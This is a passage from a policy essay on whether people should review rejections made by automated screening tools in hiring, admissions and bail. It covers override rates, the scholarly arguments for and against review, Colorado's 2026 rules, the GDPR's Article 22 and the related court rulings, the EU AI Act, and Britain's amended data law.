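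Planted cases measure how well reviewers perform, but that doesn't prove they improve review. Reviewers who expect tests may become more attentive, and feedback on missed cases could teach them what to look for. There is no good evidence of either effect in hiring.

### What an override rate can hide

Recruiters A and B in the earlier example overruled the software equally often, but only B reduced its errors. The override rate also depends on which files reviewers see. Reviewers with the assumed error rates would overturn 6.3 percent of all 8,300 rejections but about 12 percent of the 415 nearest the cut-off, without being any more careful. If a better screen wrongly rejected only 20 people, the override rate across all rejections would fall only to about 5 percent, because most of the overrides were already mistakes. A low rate can mean that the software is good or that reviewers approve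 everything, while a high rate can mean that the software is bad or that reviewers follow their own prejudices.

An employer has to follow what happens after an override to tell these apart. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) did this in *Discretion in Hiring* for the 15 service-sector companies described earlier, where managers who more often overruled the job test hired people who left sooner. Where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sign that these managers hired more productive workers. But the researchers could not see job offers, so in some apparent overrides the better-rated applicant may have turned the job down.

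*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of agreements. By contrast, two groups in Faas and colleagues' workshops designed screens with no accept or reject decision for each answer, partly to stop themselves from regrading everything. Writing reasons for 8,300 rejections would take a great deal of time, and the reasons might soon become standard phrases. A second reading of a random sample would take less time and would be harder to satisfy with a stock sentence.

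An employer could also assign rejected files to reviewers at random, as many courts do with bail cases. It could then compare how well the applicants that each reviewer advanced performed in interviews.

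## Arguments for and against requiring human review

Many people who favour mandatory review expect it to reduce errors. Others think that anyone denied a job, a college place or bail deserves a human decision, even if the human is no more accurate than the software. Some opponents trust the software more than the reviewers. Others distrust the software and think that human review only makes it look respectable.

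### Facts the software never received

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil as a powerful example of what people fear from machine decisions.

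The argument for review is that a screen can use only the information it receives, and other facts sometimes matter more. An application form might record a two-year gap in employment, for example, but not that the applicant was caring for a sick parent. A person can find and weigh such facts, so a person should look before the decision becomes final. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision.

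However, a recruiter who opens the same file has no more information than the software did. The recruiter would learn about the parent only by contacting the applicant or from a box on the form for explaining gaps, which a language model could read too. The argument therefore supports letting applicants add information at least as strongly as it supports a human reader. It is most convincing in bail, where a lawyer can tell the judge things that aren't in any record, as Hercules Shepherd's lawyer did about his school.

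### Judging each case on its own merits

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) gives a reason for human review that does not depend on accuracy. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A trained screening model generalises from earlier cases. Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

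But humans generalise too. A recruiter who distrusts employment gaps may have formed that view from other applicants. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people after hearing about a different defendant's violence. Human reviewers can at least try to set such generalisations aside, but a law cannot ensure that they do.

Huq argues that generalising is acceptable for some decisions but not others, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. If the screen had been red, only the friend would have known. Huq sees no obvious objection to using evidence like the owner's for predictions, as in bail. Blaming someone for a past act is different, because a penalty that doesn't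 depend on what people did won't deter them. On this reasoning, a university could use statistics to predict who will graduate, but could not accuse an applicant of using AI just because most applicants that year had.

The argument from individual justice is also harder to apply to competitions such as hiring and admissions. When 1,000 qualified people apply for 20 jobs, the employer has to compare them, however carefully it reads each file, and Virginia Tech has to do the same to fill its 7,000 places. The argument applies most naturally to bail, because a judge can release every defendant who deserves it.

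*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a more flexible test with three factors: individualization, uncertainty and harm. A rule needs the most justification when it takes little account of the individual, leaves a lot of doubt about the result and can do serious harm. By that test, jailing someone based on a six-point score is much harder to defend than denying someone an interview.

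### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for human review is that someone should answer for every serious decision, and software cannot be fired or put on trial. It seems to follow that a person must make or approve each of these decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this reasoning is becoming the default in American rules for government AI, but doubts that adding a reviewer is enough to preserve accountability.

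Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, gave the best-known reason to doubt requiring human review, which is that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

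A recruiter who has 15 seconds for each rejected file is in a similar position. If the screen turns out to have rejected hundreds of qualified people, the employer can say that the recruiter approved every rejection.

A legislature can make someone answerable without requiring human review by holding employers liable for the results of their AI screening. Judge Lin has already ruled that Workday may be liable as the employers' agent. This liability puts pressure on the people who choose the filter and set the cut-off, who have far more control over errors than a reviewer does. In bail, a named judge already answers for each decision, though mainly for releases that go wrong.

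### Reasons and a chance to contest

In a 2021 law review article, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should have a right to contest decisions that AI makes about them. Their reasoning, familiar from the courts, is that people who suffer a serious loss should learn the grounds for it and be able to dispute them with someone who has the power to change the result.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, sent Contestability's *Making review rights usable* to Colorado's regulators as a comment in October 2026. She argues that a right to review requires more than an invitation to appeal, because people must know the grounds for a decision before they can investigate what may be wrong with it.

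Huq objects that the people who use a right to human review will not always be those with the best cases. He thinks wealth, knowledge or social class is more likely to predict who appeals, and he doubts that reviewers can easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. He makes a similar argument about school grades set by an algorithm in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, where he expects individual appeals to make the results more regressive.

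Suppose half of the 200 qualified applicants whom the screen rejected are well off, and 45 percent of them ask for review, compared with 15 percent of the others. If reviewers overturn 60 percent of the wrongful rejections they review, they would reverse the rejections of 27 well-off applicants and only nine others, even though the screen treated both groups alike. This disparity is a strong objection to review on request, but not to prior review, which applicants don't have to request.

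Some disputes don't need a human reviewer. If the software misread an applicant's dates of employment, the employer can correct them and run the screen again. But if the dates are right and the applicant thinks a rule against employment gaps is unfair to people who stopped working to care for a parent, someone with the authority to waive the rule has to consider the complaint.

### Judgement by someone who could be in your place

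In a 2019 article, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, the people who pass judgement should be open to judgement themselves. Unlike a judge, a machine could never become a defendant. On this view, defendants deserve a judge who could one day be in their position, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

However, a judge is unlikely to become a defendant, and many judges have little in common with the people they jail. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the principle matters more than the probability. But the principle does little to help a defendant who is jailed by a judge's mistake when a more accurate machine would have released them.

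Huq adds that human judgement is not always dignified. A powerful stranger may rank people in a hurry and discuss their faults in public, so some of them might prefer an impersonal decision. Hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five minutes.

Some evidence suggests that people care who judges them. Huq cites an experiment in which some participants found the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data unfair. He suspects that this kind of objection is "little more than an aesthetic preference" and may fade as people get used to such systems. That seems too dismissive. He also cites research linking a chance to be heard by an official with greater compliance with the law afterwards, although other researchers have challenged it. If the effect is real, a fair hearing might encourage some defendants to return to court.

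### A better machine instead of a reviewer

Huq argues against a right to a human decision mainly by looking at the results for everyone, not just the person who complains. Machines often predict better than people, and reviewers who can overrule them will introduce some errors and correct others. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, he argues, the law should require better machines instead of human review.

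Huq's main example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which involved no AI but worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court began to give judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq also cites two studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk tools less accurate. Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective model for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the city's success rate in finding them dropped sharply.

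Two judges can disagree about what a crime deserves without either making a factual error, which weakens the sentencing example. The evidence on overrides is mixed. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, but the Dane County commissioners probably did not, and Jobindex's recruiters chose more balanced lists than the AI.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if about 20 percent of the people to whom it assigns a 20 percent risk go on to fail. Huq's meaning also includes due process, privacy and equality. Statistical calibration alone would give little protection, because a screen that gave each of the 10,000 applicants a 10 percent chance of being qualified would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

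Someone also has to test whether the AI screening tool works well. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, a problem known as selective labels. In hiring, this right would therefore mean little without random interviews or some other way to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed.

Huq limits his argument to decisions by the state, which would include bail and admissions at public universities but not private hiring. He also thinks machines should not make decisions that require moral judgement or that have no suitable outcome to predict. If there is no good measure of job performance, he writes, employers should abandon machine evaluation. Many hiring screens predict whether a recruiter would have interviewed the applicant, which might not be a good measure of job performance.

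Opponents of review also object that human judgement is inconsistent. Two applicants with the same file should get the same answer, but they may not if recruiters' scores change with the time of day. Consistent software, however, also repeats its mistakes in every similar case.

### Cost and extra time in jail

An employer can reasonably object to spending months reviewing rejected files if most of the rejections are correct. The objection is weaker if people review only the files nearest the cut-off.

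Delay matters more in bail than in hiring or admissions because defendants may wait in jail. Suppose judges release 60 of the roughly 100 eligible defendants New Jersey handles each day, and each of the 60 waits 12 hours for a decision. Together they spend 30 days in jail for every day the courts operate. A state could reduce that time by immediately releasing people with low risk scores and requiring a judge's review only before detention. The main objection is that some releases need conditions that a risk score cannot set, such as an order to stay away from a victim. The state could send those cases to a judge.

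### Review as cover for bad software

Ben Green also criticises mandatory review, but he is much more sceptical of the software than Huq is. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and reported evidence that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools seem legitimate without fixing them, and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) find it ironic that humans are asked to oversee algorithms meant to make up for human weaknesses.

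Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that its human reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

This is a better argument against untested review than against review itself. A law could require the evidence Green wants, for example by making employers test reviewers with planted files. His solution would also be hard to apply to private employers, who don't normally need public approval to buy software.

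Huq worries that human reviewers will worsen the decisions of good screening tools, while Green worries that reviewers will provide an excuse for using bad ones. Either could be right about a particular tool, but neither argument justifies letting an untested tool reject people without anyone looking at their files.

### What business and consumer groups wanted in Colorado

A Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 will let people request human review of some decisions that AI has influenced. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) contains the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to the state's October draft rules.

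The draft presumed that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw replied that a trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion independently, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He also complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and their effective date.

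In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) proposed asking whether people have the practical ability and authority to override the software, not whether they routinely do so. The Chamber is right that agreement with the software proves little. Recruiters A and B both agreed with it 92 percent of the time, and only B improved on it. But the Chamber's test is no better, because every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had that authority and most used it badly. The final rules, adopted in November, still presume that a score influenced an employer who reviewed it, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

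Crenshaw also asked the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as cut-offs and if-then rules, because they leave no decisions to the software. The exemption would cover a filter that rejects anyone with an employment gap, so the applicant who cared for a parent would have no right to human review under this law, even though nobody had considered her circumstances.

SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, argued that using software to sort cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable if the software accepts everyone it doesn't send to a reviewer, but not if it rejects them, because then the sorting decides their cases.

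In an earlier letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to draft requirements about who could conduct a review and how. The draft barred subordinates of the original decision-maker from conducting the review, which Crenshaw said would be difficult for small businesses. This is a fair point, although a business that gets 11 applications for a vacancy can read them all. The draft also banned reviewers from using automated decision-making technology in the review. A complete ban may be too strict, since a warning about a faulty interview transcript could help a reviewer. However, showing the reviewer the software's recommendation again would make an independent judgement less likely.

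Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. Consumer Federation of America, Fairplay and the privacy research group EPIC argued in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision from the law. They also asked for risk assessments before companies use a system, and for explanations specific enough for people to spot inaccurate data. EPIC reported in October that its counsel Kara Williams had told a public hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

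The groups also opposed giving companies 60 days to correct violations, because an employer will probably have filled the job by then. Review on request has the same problem, since a reviewer who agrees with the applicant can't offer a job that has been filled. The draft therefore called for companies to suspend adverse decisions during a review where possible, but Crenshaw objected that this could significantly delay hiring. Reviewing rejections before they take effect would largely avoid this conflict, because the job would still be open.

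### If review does not reduce errors

Recruiter A's review increased the number of errors from 150 to 190. If a legislature expects reviewers to add errors like this, it needs a reason other than accuracy to require review.

| Reason for review | Does it survive if review adds errors? | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| A person can weigh missing facts | No | Bail, where a lawyer can provide them |
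| Each case deserves judgement on its merits | Yes | Bail, where defendants do not compete |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Yes, but liability may be enough | Hiring, where an employer can blame its vendor |
| People deserve reasons and a chance to contest | Partly, since reasons are useful without a new decision | Bail, and hiring filters with fixed rules |
| Those who judge should be open to judgement | Yes | Bail |

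In hiring, the remaining arguments for requiring human review do not seem strong enough to justify 40 extra errors. Most rejected applicants would probably prefer a better chance of an interview to knowing that a person had turned them down. The law could make the employer liable and require it to give reasons without requiring a reviewer who makes the results worse.

Admissions is different if a university asks for personal essays. An applicant who writes four essays about their life can reasonably expect somebody to read them, even if software would score them more accurately. That is a good reason for a person to read the essays, but that person doesn't have to control the final score.

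The reasons based on respect are strongest in bail, but mistakes there also do the most harm. A defendant can get a human decision and be wrongly jailed because of it. A state could guarantee everyone a hearing but let judges depart from the score only to release people. This would prevent judges from jailing people whose scores favor release, but some of those freed might go on to harm someone. It would also stop judges from acting on a serious threat that the score doesn't include, so the state would need an exception for such cases.

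### Alternatives to review

An outcome audit counts results by group and position, so it can reveal disparities like those in the pymetrics data, which no reviewer could have seen in a single applicant's file. But an audit doesn't help applicants who were already rejected unless the employer reopens their cases, and selection rates don't show which of those applicants were qualified.

Published error rates would let applicants and regulators compare screens, and would make it easier to enforce a right like Huq's. But employers would decide who counted as qualified, and could choose a definition that made their screens look good. To measure these rates, they would also have to interview some rejected applicants, and even 400 random interviews gave only a rough estimate in the earlier example. New Jersey's published figures on new violent charges are similarly incomplete, because they can't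 show what detained people would have done if released.

Banning the tool would remove its errors but bring back those of the people who made the decisions before. At the Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied, for example, recruiters seemed to choose much less well than a trained model would have. A recruiter with 2,404 applications might also read only the first 200, so a ban could leave even more applications unread. A ban makes more sense for a tool that predicts the wrong thing or has failed a fair test.

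Random selection can help when there are many more qualified people than places. A lottery gives them equal chances and avoids treating tiny differences in scores as important. But somebody still has to decide who can enter the lottery. Suppose the employer has 170 interview slots and draws names from its original shortlist of 1,700. Each of the 800 qualified people on the list has a 10 percent chance, and the 200 qualified people whom the screen rejected have none.

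The employer could draw from the lenient shortlist of 3,830 instead, which would include another 150 qualified people. Each person's chance of an interview would then be about 4.4 percent, and the employer would interview about 42 qualified people instead of 80. A lottery might still suit a university with thousands of applicants who could all do the work. A lottery would be wrong for bail, because a court can release everyone who deserves it and has no reason to let chance decide who stays in jail.

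## What European and British law requires

The European Union regulates automated rejection through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and the AI Act, whose main duties for hiring and admissions software begin in December 2027. Britain kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, and in 2026 it relaxed the part that covers automated decisions.

### Article 22 and the unread application

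Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no applicant complains. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects this to human dignity, because the rule protects people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision".

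A filter that rejects an applicant for a two-year employment gap, without anyone reading her file, meets all three conditions. The GDPR's preamble lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" among its examples of significant decisions, so the rejection counts as significant even if it doesn't change her legal rights. The same is true whether the filter uses machine learning or a simple rule.

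The word "solely" is harder to apply, because an employer could have a recruiter click "confirm" on a list of 8,300 rejections and say that a person had made the decisions. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 reject such token review. They require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who spent 15 seconds on each file would struggle to meet that standard, although the guidelines set no minimum review time or share of errors to catch.

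Under Article 22's three exceptions, an employer may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants must give it freely, and many would fear being rejected if they refused. Necessity is more promising. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need an automated sift to draw up a shortlist, though that argument would fail for a vacancy with 11 applicants.

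An employer that relies on necessity or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide safeguards. The Court held that these include human intervention, sound statistical methods, a low risk of error and protection against discrimination. The last three come fairly close to the well-calibrated machine decision that Huq proposed as a replacement for human review, but the Court requires them in addition to it.

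Article 22 therefore requires a person to review each rejection before it takes effect, unless an exception applies, in which case review on request is enough. In the earlier example, review on request took about a tenth of the time but recovered less than a third as many qualified applicants.

### When a score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, and it told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores. Citing trade secrecy, it would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

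The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision could leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

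Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. The ruling gives no percentage above which a client draws strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, as the example of Recruiters A and B showed.

A ranked list of candidates raises the same problem. Suppose software ranks 10,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 500. A person decides about those 500, perhaps influenced by the ranking, but the other 9,500 go unread solely because of their rank. Under the Court's reasoning, the ranking is probably an automated decision about them. The software determined which applicants fell below the cutoff, even if the employer argues that a human chose to stop at 500. The Court has not yet ruled on a case like this.

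Responsibility may also differ in hiring, because a recruiting vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA decided for itself how to produce its scores. In that case the employer is generally responsible under the GDPR for both the ranking and the rejection, and cannot avoid Article 22 by calling the ranking the vendor's advice.

### What an explanation has to contain

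An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked how much more the company had to tell her.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, says that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. The full judgment, available on BAILII, calls this "a genuine right to an explanation". This right exists mainly so that people can use their rights under Article 22, since they cannot sensibly contest a decision they do not understand.

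An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding months. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If a company believes that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

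For the applicant with the employment gap, a useful explanation would be that she would have passed with a gap shorter than six months. She could then correct a wrong date or argue that the employer should make an exception for carers. An explanation of a game-based screen would be harder to use, because an applicant could learn that a better planning score would have changed the result without learning whether the game measured anything relevant to the job.

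The ruling concerns decisions that fall under Article 22, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely decide each case may owe applicants a less detailed explanation, even if a score influenced the recruiters. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. When a significant adverse decision is based on a high-risk system's output, the person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it.

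### Attempts to change Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of changes to EU digital law, both commonly called the Digital Omnibus. One dealt with the AI Act and is now law. EU institutions are still negotiating the other, which would amend the GDPR.

The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 to say that solely automated decisions are allowed when certain conditions are met. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the existing prohibition, which has limited exceptions, and could make automated decisions the default in employment. Several national governments also resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, keeps the prohibition.

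The governments did accept a looser reading of necessity. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, explains that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This could matter a great deal in hiring, where a person can always read an application if the employer pays for the time. Employers could more easily claim the exception, and more applicants would have to ask for a review instead of getting one automatically.

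The Council, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament had not done so a few days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

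### The AI Act's duty to design for oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is working badly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system.

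Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. A system's design must let overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, particularly when it makes recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one despite a warning.

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls a deployer, has duties of its own:

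- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's rights.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to read each rejected application. An employer might comply by assigning a trained overseer who watches pass rates and investigates anything unusual. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators chose not to require case-by-case checks in hiring.

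The Act does, however, require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Those duties could prevent some of the racial disparities that reviewers of individual files would miss.

### Which uses are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which include software that filters job applications, evaluates job candidates or determines admission to an educational institution. The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by calling a candidate score preparatory.

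In criminal justice, the list covers AI that helps a judge to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It also covers some tools that help law enforcement authorities to assess the risk of reoffending. Since February 2025 the Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A European version of the American bail scores might therefore be lawful if it met the high-risk rules.

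Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, entitles anyone arrested on suspicion of an offence to appear promptly before a judge or a similar officer, who would have to decide on bail in any case. The GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover criminal proceedings, but a separate EU directive restricts such decisions there too.

The AI Act does not cover some simple tools, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A filter that rejects every applicant with an employment gap of more than six months therefore probably falls outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR covers it. A points-based bail score might also fall outside the Act, depending on how its developers worked out the points.

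The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May the legislators agreed to postpone them. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names education and employment among the areas affected. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the duties will now begin on **December 2, 2027** for Annex III uses, which include hiring, admissions and the courts. They will begin on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

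Even after December 2027, the duties will generally not apply to a system that was on the market before then unless its design changes significantly. Vendors update their software often, so many hiring tools may lose this exemption quickly, but an employer using an older tool that rarely changes could keep the exemption for years.

### Britain allows automation with safeguards

Britain used to apply the same Article 22 as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. The amended law still has its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

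An employer in Britain can now let software reject applicants without their explicit consent and without showing that this is necessary for a contract. It still needs a lawful reason to use their data, but its legitimate interest in efficient recruitment may be enough. It must also give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

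Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Another applicant might explain on her form that she stopped work for two years because of cancer. If a language model uses that explanation in deciding to reject her, the employer needs her explicit consent or a basis in law that meets further conditions. A rule that uses only her employment dates might avoid the restriction, even though it would reject her for the same gap.

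Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. That would give employers more certainty, but it could weaken the safeguards if a quick click were enough.

Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has long distinguished active review from a token gesture. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it along with other relevant factors. The ICO wrote this for the old law, which restricted a decision only if it involved no human and had a significant effect (*What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*). The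 guidance is still useful because the new definition depends on the same distinction.

The ICO has also audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It published the results in November 2024, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO told suppliers and recruiters to monitor the tools for accuracy and bias, and to explain clearly to candidates how the tools use their data.

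### How the three models compare

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | British Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Prohibits solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions | Permits high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | Permits most automated decisions, with safeguards |
| Must someone read a rejected application? | Yes, before rejection, unless an exception applies | Not necessarily | Only if the applicant asks |
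| Does it cover a simple rule against employment gaps? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| In effect | Since May 2018 | From December 2, 2027 | Since February 5, 2026 |

The EU's prohibition offers applicants the most protection in principle, because they do not have to know about or request a review. It also gives employers the strongest reason to pretend that a person was involved. If a regulator accepts a recruiter's quick approval as a human decision, the prohibition does not apply, and applicants may also lose their rights to contest the decision and receive a detailed explanation. The prohibition therefore depends on regulators checking what recruiters actually do.

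A British employer has less to gain from pretending that a person made the decision, since it can admit that software did and offer a review. This openness is an advantage, but the safeguard has the usual weaknesses of review on request. Article 22C also sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employer to keep the job open. The government can add rules on how and when employers must provide the safeguards, and it could require a review before the employer fills the vacancy.

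## What American law requires

No general federal law gives people a right to human review when software rejects their job or university application. Colorado and California will provide one starting January 1, 2027, but only for decisions that count as automated, which the two states define very differently. Neither state requires an employer to read an application before rejecting it.

Colorado passed its first AI act in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Legislators introduced the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 1, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official page on the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). California's regulations add detail to a brief provision in the state's existing privacy law.

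### When software has influenced a decision in Colorado

Colorado's act covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a ranking, used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The technology doesn't have to involve machine learning, so a filter that rejects applicants for a two-year employment gap appears to count, although it probably falls outside the EU's AI Act.

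People get rights under the act only if the output "materially influences" a decision about something important, such as a job or a place at a university. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by limiting the choice. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

The 8,300 people the screen rejected in the hiring example would easily meet this test, because only the screen's output affected their result. People whose applications no one read because they ranked too low on a list would also meet it, since Colorado's act specifically mentions ranking.

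The act exempts tools used only to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A college could probably use AI summaries of application files, as North Carolina State University does, without giving applicants any new rights. If the software also rated each applicant as "strong" or "weak" and the rating affected the result, the exemption would not apply.

### The score on the recruiter's screen

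When a recruiter sees a score before making a decision, it is hard to tell whether the score mattered. Colorado's attorney general addressed this problem in rules adopted on November 19, 2026. If the software ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision, according to the adopted text as quoted by Staney, who writes a newsletter about recruiting.

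The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- The person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output.
- The person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The person had the authority and the expertise to conduct their own review.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while making the decision, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer could not rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns that an employer cannot rebut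 the presumption just by saying that a human made the final call.

The hiring experiments make the presumption reasonable. Participants in the University of Washington study who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still shifted their choices towards them, so a recruiter's sincere belief that the score made no difference is weak evidence. A record of the work samples and interview notes is much better evidence.

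A recruiter's decision to override the software is less useful evidence, because it can show that the recruiter was willing to disagree but not that they read the file properly. In the earlier example, Recruiter A's overrides mostly added errors. An employer could also arrange a few overrides to help its case.

The hiring manager's evidence also covers only the people she assessed. If software had cut 200 applicants to the ten she interviewed, her careful work on those ten would not show that anyone had considered the other 190. An employer that uses software at the start of the process and people at the end would therefore find it hard to escape the act.

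An employer that rebuts the presumption doesn't owe the applicant the act's notices or a later review. This gives employers a reason to review applications properly before they decide, and to keep evidence that they did. But large employers will probably find it cheaper to accept that the act applies and review only the files of people who ask.

### California's test of human involvement

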